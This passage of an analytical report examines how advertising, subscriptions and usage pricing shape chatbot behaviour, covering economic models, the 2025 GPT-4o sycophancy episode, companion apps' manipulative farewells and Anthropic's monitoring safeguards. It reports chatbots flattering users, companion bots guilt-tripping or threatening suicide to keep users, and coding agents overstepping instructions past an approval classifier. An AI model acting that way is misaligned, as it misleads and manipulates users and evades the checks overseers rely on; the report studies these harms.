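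Advertising could also influence answers more slowly, through training. If OpenAI chose between two versions of a model partly by how much each earned from ads, it might end up with one that steered conversations towards shopping, even though the model never saw an ad. OpenAI says it optimizes answers for helpfulness.

Outsiders could look for direct influence by asking the same questions on free accounts with and without ads and counting how often the answers recommend advertisers. They would need about 15,000 answers from each group to reliably detect a rise from 10 to 11 percent. SE Ranking has already collected more than three times that many answers in a day. They would also have to confirm that both groups were using the same model, because otherwise a difference in models might explain the result.

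Researchers could also test whether advertising affects ChatGPT's recommendations by following companies over time. Suppose ChatGPT recommended a group of companies in 10 percent of relevant answers before they began advertising and 14 percent afterwards, while similar companies that never advertised went from 10 to 12 percent. The advertisers' extra gain of 2 percentage points would be suspicious but not conclusive, because companies often start advertising when they launch a product, and the launch also generates news and reviews that ChatGPT might draw on. OpenAI could settle the matter by randomly delaying some new advertisers' campaigns and letting an outsider compare the answers.

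If training had made the model more commercial for all users, whether or not they saw ads, neither comparison would show it. To detect that change, an assessor would need OpenAI's training records, including the goals it rewarded and the measurements it used to choose which version to release.

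## How a company divides users between advertising and subscriptions

OpenAI makes money from ChatGPT users through both ads and subscriptions, and each business can hurt the other. An ad brings in money today but may drive away someone who would later have subscribed. A very good free plan gives subscribers a reason to stop paying. Two economic models of these problems, both from 2026, predict how good a service different users will get.

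### Deciding when to show an ad

*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models a company that decides whether to include an ad each time a non-subscriber asks a question. The user then either reads the answer or goes elsewhere, such as to a rival chatbot.

An ad earns money at once if the user reads the answer. An ad-free answer earns nothing at the time, but it gives the user a good experience. Good experiences make people more likely to return, and those who have had enough of them subscribe. Seeing many ads makes people less likely to return. The company does best if it shows an ad only when

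expected income from the ad ≥ future income gained from an ad-free answer.

Future income includes subscription payments and later ads, and the company counts a dollar next year as worth less than a dollar now.

Suppose an ad earns 10 cents if the user reads the answer, and 80 percent of users do. The ad is worth 8 cents on average. If leaving it out raises the chance that the user buys a $200 subscription by 0.05 percentage points, leaving it out is worth 10 cents, so the company should do that. If the ad were for a lawyer and earned $1 instead, the company should show it.

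| Change | Effect on advertising |
|---|---|
| The ad pays more | More ads |
| The user dislikes ads more | Fewer ads |
| An ad-free answer would impress the user more | Fewer ads |
| The company cares more about future income | Fewer ads |
| Rival chatbots improve | Fewer ads |
| The user is close to subscribing, and free users cost more to serve | Fewer ads |
| The user is close to subscribing, and subscribers cost more to serve | More ads |

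The result about rivals rests on an assumption that competition makes ad-free answers relatively more valuable in the long run.

The model predicts that two people on the same free plan can get different service. Someone who tolerates ads and asks about car insurance would see many ads, while someone who dislikes them would get mostly ad-free answers.

### A test on simulated users

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on 500 simulated users over 20 periods, then ran smaller simulations under eight market conditions. Always showing ads earned the least in all eight. The best policy earned 2.1 to 8.8 times as much and gave non-subscribers ad-free answers 64 to 93 percent of the time.

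Two of the simulation's assumptions favor ad-free answers. It counts advertising income for only 20 periods but counts each new subscriber's payments forever. It also assumes that an answer with an ad does nothing to build the good experience that leads people to subscribe. ChatGPT shows the ad below the answer, which OpenAI says is the same with or without the ad, so users may be just as impressed.

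One result is also hard to interpret. The best policy earned less when ads were highly profitable (3.85) than when they were not (7.22). Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the company giving up less when it leaves out ads that pay little. But a company that never showed ads also earned far less in the high-profit case (2.34 compared with 7.04), and ad prices can't affect its earnings. The simulation's setting for ad profitability also changes how likely users are to read ad-free answers, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

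### Why a better cheap plan reduces premium prices

*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) studies how a company with no rivals chooses the quality, amount of advertising and price of each plan. Quality covers the strength of the model, the computing spent on each answer and the number of messages allowed. Ads reduce the useful part of that quality, for example when a sponsor skews a recommendation or a worried user withholds private details.

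A user's valuation is the amount they would pay for one unit of useful quality. The company can't see anyone's valuation, so it has to offer several plans and let people choose.

Suppose there are only two users, with valuations of 0.4 and 0.9, and the company sells the second one a premium plan of quality 0.8. That plan is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the premium user, so the company could charge 0.72 if it sold nothing else. It then adds a cheap plan of quality 0.2 for the other user, at a price of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The cheap plan is worth 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 to the premium user, who would gain 0.10 by switching. To prevent that, the company has to cut the premium price to 0.62. If it doubled the cheap plan's quality and price, the premium price would have to fall to 0.52.

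Virtual value takes this loss into account. It is a user's valuation minus the income the company loses from people with higher valuations when it improves that user's plan. If valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share of people above any user is 1 minus that user's valuation, so

virtual value = valuation − (1 − valuation) = 2 × valuation − 1.

A user with a valuation below 0.5 has a negative virtual value. Improving that user's plan loses the company more income from other subscribers than it brings in, unless advertising makes up the difference.

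### A worked example

In the following illustrative version of the model, each plan has either full advertising or none. Providing quality q costs q²/2. Advertising halves useful quality and earns 0.05 + 0.3q, so ads earn more when answers are better.

Without ads, the company earns virtual value × q − q²/2 from each user, after allowing for losses on other plans. The best quality equals the virtual value, or zero if that is negative. With ads, it earns

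virtual value × q/2 + 0.05 + 0.3q − q²/2,

and the best quality is half the virtual value plus 0.3.

A user with a valuation of 0.4 has a virtual value of −0.2 and gets nothing under pure subscription. With advertising, the best quality for this user is −0.1 + 0.3 = 0.2, and the company earns 0.07. A user with a valuation of 0.9 has a virtual value of 0.8. The company earns 0.32 from an ad-free plan of quality 0.8 and only 0.295 from the best ad-supported plan, so it keeps this user's plan ad-free.

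| Valuation | Subscriptions only | Ads and subscriptions | Change in user's benefit after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Nothing | Quality 0.20 with ads, price 0.03 | +0.010 |
| 0.85 | Quality 0.70, price 0.47 | Quality 0.65 with ads, price 0.17 | −0.017 |
| 0.9 | Quality 0.80, price 0.56 | Quality 0.80 without ads, price 0.585 | −0.025 |

Premium users pay about 4 percent more for the same service because the lower plans are now a worse alternative. The 60 percent of users with valuations between 0.2 and 0.8 gain, and the top 20 percent lose. The bottom 20 percent get nothing useful in either case. Users' combined benefit rises by about 12 percent.

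The full model also allows lighter advertising. With the same figures, ad-free service would start at a valuation of 0.92, so the user at 0.9 would see a few ads.

### Who gains and who loses

Ji and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whenever ads are harmful enough that the company keeps an ad-free plan. Advertising pays for useful service for some people who would otherwise get none. Mid-tier plans are worse than under pure subscription, and premium users pay more for the same service. The sum of the company's profit and users' benefits always rises, although users as a group can lose.

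The wider access depends on the assumption that better answers make ads more valuable. Ji and colleagues base this assumption on how Google, Microsoft and OpenAI say they match ads to conversations, but nobody has yet measured the effect. If better answers didn't make ads more valuable, the company would still show ads to people with low valuations but would have no reason to give them a better service.

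In the model, cheaper computing leaves everyone at least as well off as before. The company improves its answers, shows some users fewer ads and extends ad-free service to more people. Its total advertising income can still rise because the remaining ads appear beside better answers. In one example, halving the cost of quality raised that income by 3.6 percent.

If ads do little harm, however, the company has no reason to keep any plan ad-free. In the worked example, if ads removed 30 percent of useful quality instead of half, the company would earn 0.55 from even the keenest user with ads, compared with 0.50 without. OpenAI's report that ads have not reduced users' trust is less reassuring for subscribers than it sounds, because in the model harmless ads spread to premium plans.

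### Should governments cap advertising?

A cap on how much advertising any plan can carry makes ad-supported plans more useful. Because they become better alternatives to premium plans, the company has to charge premium users less. But the cap also reduces the income that pays for quality on the cheaper plans.

Ji and colleagues give an example in which a moderate cap serves users best. In this example, full advertising eliminates 90 percent of useful quality.

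| Rule | Users' combined benefit |
|---|---|
| No limit | 0.032 |
| Complete ban | 0.042 |
| Cap at 78 percent of full advertising | 0.049 |

A regulator could still set the cap at the wrong level. In the same example, some stricter caps leave users worse off than a ban would, because they remove most of the funding for cheap plans while still allowing some harm from ads.

The paper's results imply that a slight cap on previously unlimited advertising helps users only if full advertising destroys more than half of useful quality. Labelled ads below an answer probably do much less damage than that. With the figures in the worked example, a slight cap would make users worse off as a group, and a cap never raises the company's profit.

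The economic case for capping ChatGPT's current ads is therefore weak. A rule against sponsors influencing answers would target a more serious harm, but it would be harder for regulators to enforce than a cap on visible ads. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that would make compliance with both rules easier to check. The chatbot writes its answer first, and a separate system then inserts labelled ads that the company has already approved.

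Children may need stronger protection because they are less able to recognize ads. A bill that US Senator Edward Markey introduced in March 2026 would ban chatbot advertising to minors.

### How the predictions compare with real plans

The table shows US monthly prices in early 2026, when ChatGPT's ads began. Constellation Research listed the ChatGPT prices.

| Price | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
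|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Free, with ads | Free, no ads | Free, no ads |
| About $8 | Go, with ads | No plan | Google AI Plus, no ads |
| About $20 | Plus, no ads | Pro, no ads | Google AI Pro, no ads |
| $100 or more | Pro ($200), no ads | Max ($100 or $200), no ads | Google AI Ultra ($250), no ads |

ChatGPT's plans look much like the ones Ji and colleagues predict. Go subscribers both pay and see ads, like the user with a valuation of 0.4, while people on more expensive plans see none. The ad-supported plans, Free and Go, also offered a weaker model. In April, they ran on GPT-5.3 Instant, while Plus offered GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Fritz AI's *ChatGPT Pricing in 2026* (2026). When Go arrived in the United States, Constellation Research wondered whether Plus subscribers would trade down to it. In Ji and colleagues' model, that risk makes a company hold back its cheap plans.

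The free plan has also become more generous. Fritz AI gave the plan's limit in April as ten messages every five hours. By August, free users could send unlimited text messages, according to *ChatGPT*, an Engadget guide (Bonifacic, 2026). Advertising grew quickly over the same months and may have helped pay for this, but cheaper models and competition from other free chatbots could also explain it.

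There is less evidence that advertising has raised premium prices. Plus still cost $20 in April, the same as for the previous three years. The equivalent Claude and Gemini plans cost about the same, and neither app sold ads, so companies probably base their prices more on what rivals charge than on the effect of their own ads.

OpenAI later made its $200 plan less generous. It stopped accepting new subscribers on September 10 because of demand for GPT-6 Astra, and reopened the plan on September 30 with about half the previous usage allowance, Keverenge (2026) reports in *ChatGPT’s $200 Pro plan is finally coming back*. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* attributes the lower allowance to more efficient models, and also lists a new $500 plan with faster responses. Keverenge notes that the company also removed a five-hour usage cap. Some subscribers may have received less for the same price,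 but a shortage of computing capacity explains that better than advertising does.

The free versions of Claude and Gemini are a bigger problem for the model. It predicts that half of all users get nothing useful under pure subscription, yet both companies give ad-free answers to people who pay nothing. Zhang and colleagues' model explains this better because it treats a free answer as a sample that may lead to a subscription. Anthropic has little advertising income to give up, so the sample can be worthwhile even if it attracts few subscribers. Google can also afford to keep ads out of the Gemini app for now because its search advertising brings in so much money.

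Ji and colleagues also don't model an option like the one to turn off ads on ChatGPT's free plan, because they assume that the people who care most about avoiding ads will also pay the most for quality. But many people who dislike ads can't afford a subscription.

### Rivals and hidden harms

Neither model includes rivals that respond to the company's choices. In Zhang and colleagues' model, other chatbots can become more attractive, but they never change their prices or advertising. If Claude and Gemini also introduced ads, annoyed ChatGPT users would have fewer ad-free chatbots to switch to, and OpenAI could show more ads without losing them.

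Ji and colleagues approximate competition by assuming the company gives some weight to users' benefits as well as its profit. Under this assumption, more profitable ads still raise the price of ad-free plans and lower the price of partly ad-supported ones. But the approximation doesn't show what happens when one company undercuts another, or when people use two chatbots without paying for either.

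Both models also rely on users noticing the harm that ads do. People who notice may leave, refuse to subscribe or demand a lower price, and the prospect of losing that income restrains the company. In the University of Michigan experiment, however, people struggled to detect hidden ads.

In the worked example, suppose the company secretly let sponsors influence the premium plan of quality 0.8 without subscribers noticing. Subscribers would pay the same price, and the company would earn an extra 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.29 from the user with a valuation of 0.9, almost doubling its income of 0.32. It would have a reason to hide ads in every plan, unless it feared that someone would find out.

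## Subscriptions, engagement and flattering chatbots

Anthropic's main argument for keeping ads out of Claude was that advertising rewards a company for holding people's attention. A subscription business also gains from habit and from answers that people enjoy, because a subscriber who stops opening the app will probably cancel. An easy way to please people is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

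The best-documented case is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which made the model so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. ChatGPT had no ads at the time.

### What a flat fee rewards

In this illustrative example, a subscriber pays a flat $20 a month and each answer costs the company 1 cent. With an ordinary model, 90 percent of subscribers renew each month, so the average subscriber stays for 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 months. A more flattering model raises renewals to 92 percent and the average stay to 12.5 months.

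| Model | Messages a month | Monthly income after computing costs | Income over the average stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 300 | $17.00 | $170 |
| Flattering | 450 | $15.50 | $194 |
| Flattering | 640 | $13.60 | $170 |
| Flattering | 900 | $11.00 | $138 |

Flattery is profitable in this case unless it more than doubles the number of messages. The company therefore wants subscribers to like the chatbot and return to it, but not to chat all day. If it also sold ads, the ad income from long conversations could cover their cost. Removing ads weakens the incentive to prolong conversations, but the company still has an incentive to please people.

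Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) describes subscriber cancellations as a continuing challenge for OpenAI. It also reports that ChatGPT missed its target of reaching one billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

### How users' approval enters training

OpenAI began to measure use closely in early 2023, when it hired an audience measurement company. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, recalled that colleagues questioned why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important metric, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. An OpenAI spokesperson said that return visits show ChatGPT is useful. They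 can, but the metric also counts people who come back for praise rather than help.

OpenAI also trained the model directly on users' choices. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed people two answers and recorded which they preferred. Staff called the resulting training signal LUPO, for "local user preference optimization", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report reproduced in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025). Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on the signal improved little on OpenAI's tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people compare anonymous models. Some employees warned that overusing the signal could make the model unsafe.

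In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The result depends on how much each signal counts. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model could give an honest answer or a flattering one. The scores below are illustrative.

| Answer | Main signal (accuracy, safety and so on) | User approval | Total if approval counts for 20% | Total if approval counts for 50% |
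|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Once approval counts for more than 37.5 percent of the total, training favours the flattering answer, even if nobody at the company wants a flattering model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

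OpenAI then ran A/B tests of several candidate versions, giving each to some users and comparing their behaviour with that of other users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, disagreed. A member said HH had felt off to the team because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process included no test for it, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The results from OpenAI's other tests and from users were good, so the company overrode the testers' doubts and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

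The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. Users complained almost at once. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI described the restored version, from March, as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was among "the last couple of" updates Altman had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

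### What OpenAI promised to change

In its review of the episode, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to:

- test for sycophancy before each release
- give more weight to people who try out a model by hand
- let volunteers test some updates early
- announce even small updates and describe their known limitations

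The promise that would cost OpenAI the most to keep is to block a popular model if testers find it too flattering. Outsiders can't easily see whether it has ever done so, though they can see whether it announces its updates.

OpenAI appears to have made later models safer. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o as the default model with GPT-5, which it called "less effusively agreeable". Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. By OpenAI's own count, an October update cut replies that fell short of its mental health guidelines by 65 percent.

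### Harm to users

*The New York Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. OpenAI examined a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release and estimated that 0.07 percent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Another 0.15 percent, about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

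These figures don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of its 800 million weekly users would have been ill without it, and OpenAI and some experts consider its role unsettled. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but people who were already lonely may have used ChatGPT more. The study is still a good reason not to treat frequent use as proof that a chatbot is helping someone.

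### Renewed pressure to be liked

Many users missed GPT-4o and found GPT-5 cold. Altman soon brought the old model back for paying subscribers. Of the reported decisions, this one most directly links subscriptions to a flattering product, because OpenAI knew the model was too agreeable and still restored it for the customers who could cancel. But adults who understood its faults had also asked for it, so OpenAI may have been partly respecting their choice.

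In October 2025, Turley told employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a goal of raising daily active users 5 percent by the end of the year.

Altman went further in December, when Google was gaining on ChatGPT, and called in a memo for "better use of user signals", according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). Someone who had worked on GPT-4o told the reporters that such signals had earlier given daily use a "'wow' bump". OpenAI says it now limits the influence of users' feedback and balances it with expert review. Both accounts can be true, but OpenAI hasn't published how much weight it gives to users' approval.

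When OpenAI prepared to shut down GPT-4o in February 2026, a small group of users begged Altman to keep it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had taken such users' preferences into account in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that people could adjust the newer models' warmth and enthusiasm. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which training models to be warmer made them substantially more sycophantic, especially towards users who revealed that they were vulnerable. OpenAI may adjust warmth by a different method, but it would still be sensible to test each setting for sycophancy.

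### The planned adult mode

In autumn 2025, OpenAI also planned to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. The company had banned developers from using its models for adult content in 2021, after its experience with Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend or partner. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to cope with depression or suicidal thoughts.

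Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI during that period, told the *Times* that some of the later harm to ChatGPT users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI said it would ask a new council of outside experts how erotic conversations might affect users' well-being, but it announced its plan to allow such conversations before getting the council's answer.

### Do people prefer flattery?

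The A/B test of HH is the most direct evidence that flattery brings people back, because it measured what users did. The evidence is still incomplete, because OpenAI has not published the size of the effect and HH also differed from the earlier version in its memory and other features, which may have brought some users back.

Some users, however, complain publicly about flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Many users found the praise irritating or distrusted it. One said they had deliberately suggested bad ideas for a start-up and the chatbot had supported all of them. But people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirmation and found it helpful.

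People who post on a forum may have different tastes from people who don't. The same person can also prefer the kinder of two answers each time and later grow tired of constant praise. OpenAI's first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), supports the second explanation. The company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

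### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika depend more heavily on users' attachment. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a scripted goodbye and recorded the reply.

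| App | Ads at the time | Paid extras | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | Yes | 59% |
| Talkie | Yes | Yes | 57% |
| Replika | No | Yes | 31% |
| Character.AI | No | Yes | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | No | 0% |

The five apps other than Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used manipulative goodbyes an average of 37.4 percent of the time. Two apps without ads used them about twice as often as Chai, which had ads, so advertising can't be the only cause. Six apps are too few to separate the effect of ads from other differences. The replies don't prove that the companies intended to manipulate users, since users create many of the characters on some of these apps, and a model playing a needy character may beg someone to stay without any instruction from the company.

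The researchers then tested whether these tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. The companion replied with either a friendly farewell or a manipulative message, and people could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

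| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or friendly farewell | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that the user will miss something | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretending to hold the user back by force | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Complaining that the user is leaving too soon | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Saying the companion needs the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

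The hint "before you go, I want to say one more thing" kept people in the conversation longest, and the second experiment found no significant increase in their intention to leave the service. A company that watched only usage and cancellations might therefore see no reason to stop using the hint. The neediest and most forceful replies would be riskier for the company, because they also made people more likely to say it deserved to be sued.

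Curiosity explained part of the hint's effect, and anger led some people to send short replies to the more aggressive messages, but enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In about three quarters of the continued conversations that the researchers read, the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many stayed to be polite. One person, whose companion had pretended to grab them, offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST".

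In a third experiment, the hint also worked equally well after 5 or 15 minutes of conversation, so people didn't need a long relationship with the chatbot to respond to it. But the participants were new to the companion, and the extra time averaged less than two minutes. The final experiment measured what people said they would do after reading a single exchange, which may not predict whether real customers cancel.

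The pressure can be much stronger for people in long relationships with AI companions. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun such relationships, all romantic, between the ages of 18 and 25. One companion threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. They recruited partly from people who had posted online about their experiences, so the interviews show that such behaviour occurs but not how often.

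### Did the revenue model cause the flattery?

Advertising can't have directly caused the GPT-4o episode, since ChatGPT had no ads until February 2026. Subscriptions are a plausible cause, but most of ChatGPT's users paid nothing, and nobody has published evidence that managers chose HH to increase renewals. OpenAI also wanted a high rank on LM Arena and a large audience to impress investors, and many engineers considered users' preferences a reasonable measure of helpfulness. A nonprofit that trained its chatbot on the same thumbs-up data could have made the same mistake.

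Vecchione and colleagues argue that commercial incentives favour designs that deepen engagement. Their interviews with 18 people who used chatbots for emotional support show how reliance develops, often starting with ordinary tasks such as drafting emails. Several participants had turned to a chatbot because they couldn't afford therapy. One remote worker described Claude as a "pseudo friend", so people can also come to depend on a chatbot without ads. But interviews with users can't show why a company designed its product as it did.

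Comparing how much ChatGPT and Claude flatter people wouldn't settle the question either. OpenAI and Anthropic use different training data and methods, and Anthropic was testing for sycophancy years before OpenAI. A better test would follow one company as its sources of revenue changed. An evaluator embedded at OpenAI could check whether the company gave return visits more weight in release decisions after it began selling ads, and whether this made its models more flattering. An evaluator embedded at Anthropic could check whether subscribers' renewal rates influence which version of Claude the company releases.

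### Character.AI

Character.AI, an app where people chat with invented or famous characters, went bankrupt even though it held users' attention for far longer than most apps. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. Its active users spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on the app, according to a sworn statement by its chief executive, Colin Adams, described in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026).

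That attention brought in little money. In August 2026, the company earned $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from ads, or about 44 cents for each of its 12 million monthly users. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so its costs were more than $1.10 per user. Computing made up 45 percent of those costs, or roughly $6 million a month, which was more than the company's revenue. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) notes that a companion app's computing costs rise with every conversation.

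Character.AI started with subscriptions and added ads in mid-2025. Within 14 months, ads supplied almost half of its revenue. Users who chat for hours but don't subscribe are expensive to serve, and ads earn some revenue from them. 404 Media, a technology news site, found that the company had also replaced several models that users liked, and one user described the new model as "lobotomized".

Young users' attachment to the app created a separate problem. Families sued, alleging that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using it, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company began restricting open-ended chats for users under 18 in October 2025 and eventually ended them. This was a costly safety measure for an app popular with teenagers, but it came only after lawsuits and pressure from regulators,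 so it is weak evidence of what the company would have done voluntarily.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) sets out the rules for selling its assets. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company told the court that legal costs contributed to its failure, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them. Adams also works for the firm that Character.AI proposed as its financial adviser in the sale, so he had some reason to present a sale as unavoidable.

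Disney offered $20 million to license some of Character.AI's intellectual property, but not to run the app. Rijo reported in October that the app would shut down unless a buyer wanted to keep it running, and that the sale had to close by December 17.

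## Selling to businesses and governments

Character.AI lost money partly because people who chat for hours cost more to serve than they pay. A developer that charges by usage earns more from heavy users, since a business that uses ten times as many tokens pays ten times as much. The developer has less reason to flatter users, because the manager who approves the bill is often not the person using the model. But it also earns more when each task takes more computing, and its large customers can demand changes to the product.

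### What business customers reward

Businesses want a service that stays available and behaves predictably. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-notice computing in the third quarter of 2026, which helped it keep up with demand. Extra capacity does little for safety in itself, but predictable behavior makes a model easier to test.

Security features can protect outsiders as well as the customer. For example, Anthropic monitors for stolen login details, which a criminal could use to run a powerful model at someone else's expense. Legal agreements offer narrower protection, such as safeguarding patients' records, and don't help the victims of a cyberattack. Hospitals need a supplier that accepts duties under US health privacy law, so Anthropic signs agreements with them and specifies which setups may use its strongest models.

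Usage-based pricing also rewards developers for using more computing per task. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a company that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. In April, Anthropic raised the default effort setting in its coding tool, Claude Code, so the model used more tokens unless users changed it. Extra reasoning can prevent mistakes, so this isn't necessarily bad for safety, but the developer also gets paid for wasted work. The main restraint is that customers may switch to cheaper models, a risk that one chief executive told Axios was "existential and, frankly, escalating".

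Safety checks conflict more sharply with revenue when AI agents work unsupervised for long periods, because an agent that stops at 6 p.m. to ask permission earns the developer nothing until someone answers in the morning. In March 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Code an "auto mode", in which a classifier approves or blocks many actions instead of the user. Anthropic's engineers reported that users had been approving 93 percent of requests, so the old check may have offered little protection. But in their tests, the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Auto mode is safer than having no checks, but less safe than having a person read each request carefully.

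Customers also dislike refusals, especially when their work is legitimate. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 blocked fewer than 5 percent of sessions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. At that rate, most customers probably rarely noticed the safeguards, but the figure doesn't measure how many dangerous sessions got through.

A developer that charges by use can lose business as soon as a rival releases a better model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, Fable 5.1 on August 31 and Fable 5.2 on November 9, 83 and then 70 days apart. An Anthropic executive told Fortune (2026) that Fable 5 was released when it was because the company had more confidence in its safeguards. The government ordered the model's suspension within days. Frequent releases can deliver better safeguards sooner, but they leave less time to test each model.

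### A safeguard that put off customers

Many businesses pay for zero data retention, which means the developer doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. With Fable 5, Anthropic stopped offering this for its strongest models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the company keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days, then deletes them unless it is investigating a safety problem or the law requires it to keep them. Automated systems search the data for signs of misuse. The retention rule applies to Fable and Mythos models, even when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

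Anthropic introduced the rule because someone can spread an attack over many conversations. One account might ask for help mapping a company's network, another about a flaw in its software, and a third for a program to copy files. Each request could pass as ordinary security work, and a system that discards each one immediately after checking it can't connect them. Anthropic says it did not create the rule to train models on business customers' data, and that it has never done so without explicit permission.

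The rule overrode an arrangement in some customers' existing contracts. Banks and law firms often have strict duties about who may hold their clients' information, and letting another company hold it can mean notifying every client. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, as did the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark and did not want Anthropic to hold its private test questions. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule.

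Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic also discusses the problem on page 49 of its S-1, and he counts the problem among the reasons for the company's weak third quarter. Several other things went wrong in the same months, so no one can tell from the slowdown how much the rule cost.

Competition added to the pressure on Anthropic to drop its data retention requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic backed away from the rule at the start of September, after OpenAI adopted zero retention. Anthropic let eligible businesses use Fable without retention for a limited time while it built a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

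Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company designed its new monitoring system with more than 100 businesses. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and control the encryption keys. Anthropic's software still searches a rolling period of activity for warning signs, but it sends alerts to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that by November 23, business customers could keep their prompts and answers on their own servers.

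The redesign may preserve most of the safeguard when a customer is the victim. A bank, for example, wants to know if someone has stolen an employee's login, and its security team can act on the alert. The safeguard is weaker when the customer is misusing the model, because the alert may go to the people responsible. Anthropic's filters still check requests as they arrive, and the company can still enforce its usage policy. But it has published few technical details, so outsiders can't judge whether the system can link the parts of an attack spread across several companies' accounts.

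Until customers with the temporary exemption move to the new system, Anthropic has no stored conversations from them in which to look for patterns. It accepted this weaker safeguard because it was losing business over the original.

### Choosing who may buy

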